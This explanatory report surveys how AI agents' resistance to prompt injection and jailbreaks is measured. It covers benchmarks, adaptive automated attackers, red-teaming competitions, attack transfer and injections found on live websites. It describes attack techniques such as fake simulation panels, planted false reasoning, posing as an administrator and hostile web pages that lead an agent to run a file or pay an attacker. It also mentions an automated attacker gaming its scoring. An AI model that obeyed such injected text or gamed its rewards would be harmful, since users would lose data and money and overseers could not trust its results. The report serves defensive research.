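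Rehberger attacked an agent without telling it to do anything harmful. He built a website that looked like an ordinary archive and had the agent summarise it. Obstacles on the site led the agent, through a series of reasonable-looking steps, to run a file he had planted, even though it had refused to run an unknown program along the way.

The 4.1% limit and the 60% to 80% success rate are compatible because they describe different attacks. If the firm had run 72,000 scenarios of the same kind without a success, the limit would have fallen to about 0.004%, but Rehberger's attack would have worked just as well. His sample was too small to give a precise rate, but even one success shows that the reported zero didn't cover attacks of his kind.

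Large tests of a different problem show the same effect. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested whether 15 commercial models would comply with harmful requests from their own users. Cisco used about 30,000 single prompts, or around 2,000 per model, enough to make random error small. When attackers could continue the conversation after a refusal, their success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4 and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro.

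The models' ranking also changed. Single-prompt attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often, but attacks over longer conversations succeeded only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of all 15 models. A buyer who relied on the single-prompt test would have rejected the model that did best in longer conversations. These attacks were jailbreaks, not prompt injections, so the rates don't carry over to agents, but the statistical problem is the same.

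Some testers report a zero as a minimum cost of finding an attack, which makes the role of the search method clearer. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes the nonprofit's search for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each of four models. It found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost of finding one on either model above $14,200.

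This figure shows how much effort went into looking for attacks, which a zero alone doesn't. But it applies only to FAR.AI's method, which was built from publicly documented techniques, and a new technique might take much less effort. The zero also depends on the definition of success, because an attack that worked on half the requests in an area would not have counted.

### Benchmarks that wear out

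A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too well for it to distinguish between them any longer. This happened to Agent Red Teaming, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark built from a spring 2025 competition. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes nearly 2,000 participants making 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. On a selection of the attacks, a single try worked 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, and nearly every attack succeeded within ten tries.

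By mid-2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Part of that improvement was surely real, since attacks that once worked on almost every model now failed. But the attacks were more than a year old, and developers had had plenty of time to train against their techniques. A near-perfect score can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new techniques.

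Anthropic replaced the old benchmark with the 28-scenario benchmark, which has more realistic tasks, includes computer use, and distinguishes models better at low numbers of attempts. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable, but developers can still compare older and newer models by running the older ones on the new benchmark, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

Training can also make test results harder to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company all the data on attacks against its own models and against open models, so that it could improve its defences. Users benefit when a developer trains a model to resist these attacks. But if testers later run the same attacks, the score partly reflects that training, and a low score becomes a poor guide to how the model will handle new attacks.

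The 28 scenarios were new, which reduces this problem, but model developers also helped to build that benchmark. Anthropic states that its 129 browser environments never appeared in training but does not say this about the 1,130 Gray Swan attacks. Gray Swan now keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results. Similarly, if engineers adjust a probe used as a detector until it catches every attack in a test set, a zero on that set does not show that the probe will catch other attacks.

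Even attacks that a model has never seen may be a poor sample of those it will face. The 1,130 attacks date from early 2026, months before Opus 5 came out, and the selection favoured attacks that worked on several models, so they are very unlikely to include any that exploit a weakness found only in Opus 5. The score also depends on which models the attacks originally worked on. In the earlier competition, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a vulnerable open model, also worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score on a test made up only of those attacks, although participants had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

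### Scores for differently protected models

Different companies' scores may not be directly comparable. On the 28-scenario benchmark, Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but reached its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. If Sol had some, the gap between the underlying models may be even larger than the gap between their scores. The comparison also doesn't show how the finished products rank, because Anthropic's products usually add probes and OpenAI's may add other defences.

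A model can also do badly because attackers have practised on it. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable with the others, since participants had attacked that model to produce the library. A model can benefit if the attacker practised on different models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker planted instructions in 85 recorded agent sessions, which the testers replayed on Beam. The attacker had trained against Claude models, so some of its failures against Beam may have come from a poor match between attacker and target, and the report advises caution in comparing models.

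Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, has newer results. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself, unlike the private ones it runs for AI companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers broke Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. They broke Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The test still clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to rank the top two.

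Carbon's score also shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. PromptArmor, a security company, advertised its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% result for Carbon now contradicts that. Argon's 2.3% and the 2.0% that Opus 5 scored in July don't establish that Opus 5 is more resistant, because Gray Swan has since moved to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark and the two models may have faced different attacks.

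## How strong an attacker the defences must withstand

Test results depend on how skilled, well informed and persistent the attacker is, so testers have to decide what kind of attacker to use. Many security researchers want a defence to withstand the best possible attacker, since real attackers may eventually become that good. Others prefer to test against today's attackers, most of whom use crude methods and know little about their victims. This choice can change the attack success rate against the same defence from near zero to over 90%. It matters less for limits enforced outside the model, because a payment program that blocks transfers to unknown accounts will block them however skilled the attacker is.

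### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers still assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against such an attacker. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection.

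The automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues used all repeat the same loop. A program proposes texts, scores the target's responses, and keeps and revises the most promising texts. The gradient-based version uses the target's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. It requires full access to the model and is still unreliable, and they used it only against RPO.

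In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes the attack texts. It has five tries in each session and receives the target's response and a score after each one. Over 32 sessions on each case, training makes the model more likely to use approaches that scored well. The search attack keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts and involves no training. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites these attempts based on the target's responses, and another model rates each new attempt from 1 to 10. The search can query the target up to 800 times.

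The table shows attack success rates before and after the attacker adapted. Eight of the defences have a static figure, which comes from a fixed attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for all of these except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special symbols | 28% | 99% |
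| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by an automated search | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections in text | 15% | 90% |
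| PromptGuard | Detects injections in text | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections in text | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | – | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 0% | 89% |

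The adaptive-attack figures for the eight AgentDojo defences are scenario-level rates, and the attacker had up to 800 tries per case. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker raised its score by repeating the same string many times.

PIGuard did best among the detectors, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without any defence.

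GPT-5 Mini's results show most clearly that a 0% success rate for a fixed attack can be weak evidence of security. With no added defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against this model, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who had run only the fixed attack could not have told this model from a secure one.

The results also show that a defence can delay an attacker without stopping one. The search eventually succeeded in 100% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B and 96% against MetaSecAlign, a defended model based on it, but the median number of tries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. That delay could matter to an attacker who risks detection with every try, though it would hardly matter to one who can practise in private.

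### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injected text for 40 challenges and revised it after watching the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Although they didn't know whether a defence was in place, they beat every challenge.

The contest and the automated search had 29 cases in common. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many participants tried each case and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. In 2025, automated attacks were therefore already about as good as some dedicated individuals, though not as good as a crowd.

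Most of the human submissions failed. When a defence protected an agent running GPT-5 or GPT-5 Mini, about 0% to 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the defence and the model's settings. In one challenge, MELON cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. Participants differed in skill and chose what to attack, so these figures can't precisely measure how well a defence works.

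### Whether the result holds for 2026 systems

The automated search attacked models from 2025 or earlier, and four of the 12 defences were tested on tasks unrelated to agents. The attack on StruQ, for example, only had to make a model print a chosen phrase. Nasr and colleagues also didn't test a product like Claude Code with auto mode. They found that combining several detectors didn't stop their attacks, but those detectors all examined text. An action classifier like auto mode's is a different obstacle because it never reads the attacker's words.

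Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out CaMeL and similar systems because these plan before reading, which would have made most of the attacks fail by design. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Progent kept attack success rates low under adaptive attacks, although those attacks may have been weak.

Training methods have changed too. Nasr and colleagues compare the defences they broke with early work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks against the model throughout training worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of attack generated. OpenAI and Anthropic now train their models on a continuing supply of new attacks, which is closer to the method that worked. The 96% rate against MetaSecAlign is therefore a poor estimate for Claude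 Opus 5.

The warning about static tests has held up better than the individual rates. An assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, resisted almost all unoptimised emails, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker nearly always succeeded against it. Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode also came after a test that had found no successful attacks. These results don't prove that every current defence would fail, but a low success rate for fixed attacks is still no better evidence than it was in 2025.

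### A simple filter that beat the benchmarks

A defence can also look strong because the benchmark is faulty. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter they call the Sanitizer. Whenever a tool returns a result, a language model reads it alongside the user's request and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. The agent sees only the rewritten version. The filter needs no special training and used the same prompt for every benchmark.

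| Benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent | Attack success without a defence | With the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | 68.8% | 16.3% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the attack success rate on ASB was 16.3%. They explain that some of ASB's "attack" tools are harmless, so the filter leaves the instructions in place, but the benchmark counts any call to those tools as a successful attack. On the other three benchmarks, a prompt and an ordinary model were enough to bring the rate almost to zero, so those benchmarks can no longer show whether a more elaborate defence is any better.

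ASB has a worse fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent vulnerability came from the benchmark. Shi and colleagues used ASB to test Progent. The 70.3% they measured without a defence is probably due largely to the same rule, and Progent's improvement on ASB may be overstated.

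The measures of useful work are also unreliable. On ASB, a model could get a perfect score by calling every available tool at every step, even if it did not do the task sensibly. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker. Another task requires the agent to send a summary to a colleague, but counts as failed if the colleague receives two messages. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such errors, the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

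They then built a stronger test in three stages, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It starts with the benchmark's existing attacks. If these fail, it tries seven templates that present the harmful instruction as trustworthy background information, sometimes alongside an obvious attack as a decoy. If the templates fail too, a language model with information about the defence revises the attack over ten rounds.

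| Defence | Existing attacks | Added by disguised templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor here is a research defence that shares its name with the security company mentioned earlier. It uses a language model to find and delete injections, and its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. Seven fixed templates defeated it in most cases, without any automated search. The Sanitizer held up better, but 30% may still be too low an estimate, because the search ran for only ten rounds and the median first success in Nasr and colleagues' tests took 13 or more tries.

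### 464 attackers and 13 models

The Gray Swan competition, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, gives a better picture of what people can do against commercial models. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts. The attacks covered 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools such as an online shop, 15 involved coding and 8 involved computer use. Participants saw the models under made-up names, so a developer's reputation couldn't influence their choice of target.

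Under the competition's concealment rule, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded in every scenario they tried against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 13 of 37 against Opus 4.5. The organisers had asked for additional filters to be turned off, so these results are for the models alone.

The number of successful attacks against each model also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that participants would have found many more in a longer competition.

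A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, both score about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, higher ability went with slightly lower attack success, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more. If they are right, buyers can't assume that more capable models will be more resistant.

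A few skilled people had a large effect on the results. One participant wrote all 63 near-copies of a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Versions of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. By contrast, Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 general strategies, and the most successful, planting false reasoning steps, worked in 4.3% of attempts, not far above the average of 3.2%. An attacker's skill in writing the attack apparently matters much more than knowing which strategy to use.

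### Why attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

Transfer means that an attack found against one model also works on another. To measure it, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two more. Overall, 53% of these attacks worked on the open model Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Success rates depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked against.

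| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models share. Attacks on vulnerable models can rely on simpler tricks that a better-trained model has learned to resist.

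An invented example shows how this produces the asymmetry. Suppose there are ten kinds of trick. A robust model resists nine, and a weak model resists only three of those nine. Any successful attack on the robust model must use the tenth trick, which also works on the weak model, so every such attack transfers. Attacks on the weak model can use any of seven tricks, and if attackers use all seven equally often, only one attack in seven will also work on the robust model.

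Real models' weaknesses don't overlap this neatly, since some attacks that beat Opus 4.5 failed on other models. But success rates of 44% to 81% are close to the highest one could expect, because an attack doesn't always work twice even on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the same Claude and GPT models the attacks had originally beaten, the success rate was often not far above 50%.

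Part of the asymmetry may come from how the attacks were collected. The sample included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, all from the minority of scenarios where a participant had succeeded against it. Those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common. A fairer comparison would use attacks on different models from the same scenarios. Even so, the gap between 0% and 44% seems too large for these explanations to account for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also transferred well to other companies' models.

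Attackers therefore do best to develop their attacks on a robust model. An attack developed on a free open model, which anyone can run in private, is unlikely to work on the strongest commercial models. To develop one that does, an attacker will usually have to send many attempts through the developer's own service, where the developer may notice them. This gives developers of strong models some protection, which a test using attacks transferred from weak models would not measure. Users of weaker models are less protected, since they are exposed to attacks developed on other models.

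### Does the laboratory attacker know too much?

Testers give attackers advantages that few criminals have. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers could see the victim's conversation. In the attacks on detectors, the search used each detector's confidence score to measure whether a change had brought the attack closer to passing. A criminal who emails a stranger doesn't know what the stranger will ask the agent to do, and may never learn why an attack failed. A defence that fails in testing may therefore still stop a criminal.

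Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say detectors can be useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. But they would not call a defence secure if an attacker could defeat it in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

Keeping a defence secret is a weak form of protection, at least for the designs in this study. In the tests of MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The contest participants also didn't know about the defences, and they still beat every challenge.

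When the attackers' search succeeded, the median number of tries to the first success was 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and at most 110 for any combination of model and defence in the AgentDojo tests. A limit of ten tries would have prevented many of these successes, but a limit of several hundred would have prevented few.

An attacker can also make those tries outside the victim's inbox. Anyone can subscribe to a popular browser agent, practise on a test account until an attack works, and send the victim only the version that worked. The attacker still has to guess the victim's request and the contents of the mailbox, but many people ask for the same things, such as a summary of their new mail. Practising is much harder against a company's private agent, because outsiders can't see its instructions and tools. The laboratory attacker is therefore more realistic for a mass-market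 product than for a private one.

Testers can separate these advantages by varying what the attacker sees. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one automated attacker that uses the probabilities the target assigns to its outputs and another that receives only the text. If a defence fails against both, the failure doesn't depend on privileged access.

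### What attackers do on the open web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, but most of the pages this found were articles about prompt injection. It then had its Gemini model judge whether the text seemed out of place, and had people check the results.

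Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as instructions to adopt a silly tone, or harmless requests about how to summarise the page. Others were meant to make AI assistants recommend a site's business or to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never stops loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files. These were mostly simple experiments or pranks, and Google considered the file-deleting example it examined unlikely to work. It saw little use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

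Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose by 32%. This is a sign of growing interest, but the scale of the problem is unclear from a percentage alone, because an increase from 50 pages to 66 would also be 32%. The archive leaves out most social media and contains no private email. Because the search began with familiar phrases, it would have missed a polite forged approval, or a site like Rehberger's that contains no command. The scan is therefore only weak evidence that skilled attackers are rare, though it is good evidence that crude attacks are common among the visible ones.

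Other security companies have found attacks with a clearer criminal purpose. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents examples that the security firm Forcepoint found on live websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Another seemed designed to discover which AI systems were vulnerable, perhaps to prepare for a more harmful attack. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, counted 22 techniques in attacks it had detected. These attacks included the first it had seen that used text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

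Zscaler, another security firm, found two campaigns and tested them on an agent of its own. In one, attackers used a fake documentation page for programmers to tell coding agents to buy a licence key to fix an error. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that 4 of the 26 models Zscaler tried paid the attacker $3 in cryptocurrency for the key. In the other, attackers tried to make agents treat a fake cryptocurrency site as the real one, and SC Media reports that this failed.

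Laboratory researchers would consider the licence-key attack basic, yet it worked on about 15% of the models. The site's operator also tried to cheat human programmers, so adding text for agents probably took little extra effort. When an attack takes little effort, the attacker doesn't need a high success rate or a method that works on the best model. A small payment is also less likely to attract the user's attention than a large one.

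Some attackers seem to have begun organising this work. SC Media reports that Zscaler traced the licence-key campaign to a GitHub account with ten repositories for similar sites, which used various pretexts to request small payments from agents. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and concluded that the attackers were using shared tools. But Help Net Security notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. This looks like the early stage of a criminal trade.

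The most serious known attacks have come from researchers. Hive Security, a security blog, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email that would make Copilot send company files to the attacker when it later summarised the mailbox. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. As a demonstration, EchoLeak isn't evidence that criminals were stealing files this way, but it shows that a widely used product was open to an attack far more damaging than anything Google found on the web, and that the attack could work without access to the victim's screen.

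### Whether stronger AI will close the gap

The attacks on the web may be crude because attackers had little to gain, more than because they lacked ability. Google points out that injection used to be difficult and that hijacked systems often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably, so criminals had better uses for their time. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now automate some of their work with AI.

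AI can already replace some of the skill and patience that a good attack requires. Nasr and colleagues used a 2025 model to search for attacks. The search succeeded by trying known strategies in many forms, such as different languages, file formats and disguises, and by learning from each failure. It didn't appear to find any wholly new strategy. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would also raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini. A criminal with such a program would need access to the target and money for the queries, but not expertise.

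Better models can help a criminal research a victim and guess what the victim will ask the agent to do, but they can't show the criminal the private conversation or the agent's response, both of which a laboratory attacker can see. The gap between real and laboratory attackers will therefore probably shrink faster for attacks that work on almost anyone, such as a fake documentation page, than for attacks that depend on the details of one person's inbox.

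Defenders will have the same models as attackers, and some advantages. A developer can attack a product before release, read its detectors' scores, and correct a weakness for every user at once. But an attacker can study the finished product for months and needs only one method that works. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes injection as an evolving threat with no permanent solution. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models.

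Today's criminals are therefore a poor standard for testing a product that will stay in use as attackers improve. A test against a strong attacker is more informative, provided the developer also reports what the attacker needed to succeed. A defence that fails only if the attacker can read the victim's conversation and make 500 attempts is much safer than one that fails against a stranger's first email, but attacks on either could succeed 90% of the time in a laboratory. Developers could tell the two apart by repeating the test with an attacker who has less information and fewer attempts, as the MELON experiment did for knowledge of the defence.

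## Finding attacks that nobody has listed yet

Developers need new attacks as well as strong attackers to test an agent before release, because a model may already have learned to resist the old attacks. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute used tasks from AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a recent model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote attacks for that particular agent, and the best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

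The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI concludes from the study that evaluations have to adapt, because red-teaming can reveal new weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks. It later worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies on the paper about the competition with 464 attackers. MeriTalk reports that CAISI asked companies in January 2026 how they measure and improve the security of their agents.

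### Experts, competitions and bounties

Expert red-teamers can change the whole situation an agent faces, not just the wording of a message. Johann Rehberger built a website whose obstacles led Claude Code, step by step, to run his file. A program that could only rewrite one email would not have found that attack. Around the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote in its post on browser agents that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Automated attackers have improved since then.

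The main drawback of using experts is that they take a long time to find attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) calls manual search slow and inefficient, especially as models change quickly, and built an automated system to attack its Gemini models continuously. A small team may also keep returning to the techniques its members know best.

Open competitions get more people looking for attacks. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in spring 2025, offered $171,800 in prizes and set new goals every week so that participants couldn't rely on one discovery for the whole month. Experts from the British and American institutes judged the entries. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, which cost about ten cents each in prize money, though the organisers also had to pay for the models and the judging.

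Developers often replay attacks from a competition against later models, but in a live bug bounty, people attack the new model itself. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran one for a week on Claude Sonnet 5 and several other models. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. This encouraged participants to move on to other scenarios after a success. It also lowered the measured attack success rate, because a participant could add many failures to the count but only one success.

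| Model | All attempts | Coding | Tool use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0.41% | 0% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 3.3% | 0.83% | 0.45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | – | – | – |

The success rate against the weakest model was 14.29%. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not included because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export-control directive.

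Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied in the bounty, but in Anthropic's coding and browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded more than 20 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. A developer who had run only the bounty would have thought the two models equally resistant. Participants had one week to attack three or four scenarios per surface, so they may not have found Opus 4.8's worst weaknesses.

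Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model in July 2026, and it promised to add the results to the system card later. People could therefore use Opus 5 before the bounty's participants had tried to attack it.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

The automated attacker that wrote the resignation-letter email is itself a language model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Suppose its goal is to make the agent forward a private document while sorting the user's mail. The search goes as follows:

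1. The attacker proposes an injection to place in one of the emails.
2. A simulator runs the agent on the user's task with that email in the inbox.
3. The simulator returns a trace of everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The trace might show, for example, that the agent noticed the request but considered it unrelated to the task.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, repeating this several times before it commits to a final version.
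5. If the final version works, the attacker receives a reward, and training makes it more likely to use similar approaches in future.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle rewards that come late. Some of the attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and only the end of the task showed whether they had succeeded. The automated attacker in *Learning to Inject* (2026) also receives its reward only at the end. That reward depends on whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal and also finished the user's task, since users are less likely to notice a hijacking if their work still gets done. A developer running a simulation can check whether the user's task was finished, which a criminal usually can't see.

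OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks, giving priority to those that still succeed. The traces can also reveal problems outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the agent's safety instructions. In December 2025, after the attacker had found a new class of injection, OpenAI sent all Atlas users a newly trained agent with stronger safeguards. The company calls this cycle a rapid response loop. OpenAI can also have the attacker imitate techniques that the company sees criminals using.

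Some of the strategies the attacker found had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. This is good evidence that the method can find new attacks. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so users can't tell how much safer the update made them.

### Training attackers and defenders together

OpenAI later expanded this approach. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that trains at the same time as the models it attacks, a method called self-play. In each round, the software chooses a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place for the injection. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, then submits one. The attacker is rewarded if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender is rewarded for resisting and completing the user's task. Training then updates both.

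The attacker may change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, because a real attacker could not rewrite everything the agent sees. Automatic checks reject attacks that break these rules, and the attacker gets no reward for them, because otherwise it could learn to cheat. It can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one exercise, the defender was told to avoid certain symbols, and the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation.

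OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. One later strategy was to plant text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's conclusion as its own. In a hard test of this technique, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered the same technique at about the same time, so developers can't assume they will have time to fix a weakness before others find it.

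Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

In scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red had a much higher success rate against GPT-5.1 than the human participants did. Anthropic's view that people are better at creative attacks concerns a different ability, because the competition had already fixed the task, the harmful goal and the place for the attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

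GPT-Red's very large automated search left weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that human attackers could exploit. When OpenAI reran human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, none succeeded. But the human attacks in Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which people had developed on other models, had a 20.0% chance of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. That benchmark favours attacks that work widely, so the gap between the two results doesn't precisely measure what GPT-Red missed.

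Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images or develop over several turns. GPT-Red is also limited to one tool result or a few files, so it would have difficulty finding an attack like Rehberger's, which depended on a whole website.

### Borrowing attacks from older models

Shade, the Gray Swan attack tool used in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. For the coding tests it reused attacks developed on earlier models, but for the computer-use tests it apparently optimised its attacks against the new model.

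Transferred attacks mainly show whether a new model still has its predecessors' weaknesses, so the measured success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker was trained against the model being tested. Shade's training included Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 5. Its coding attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 36 of 40 scenarios with reasoning on and in all 40 with it off. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded in 7 with reasoning on and 6 with it off. Sonnet 5 may well be more resistant, but Anthropic warns that the two models' results aren't directly comparable.

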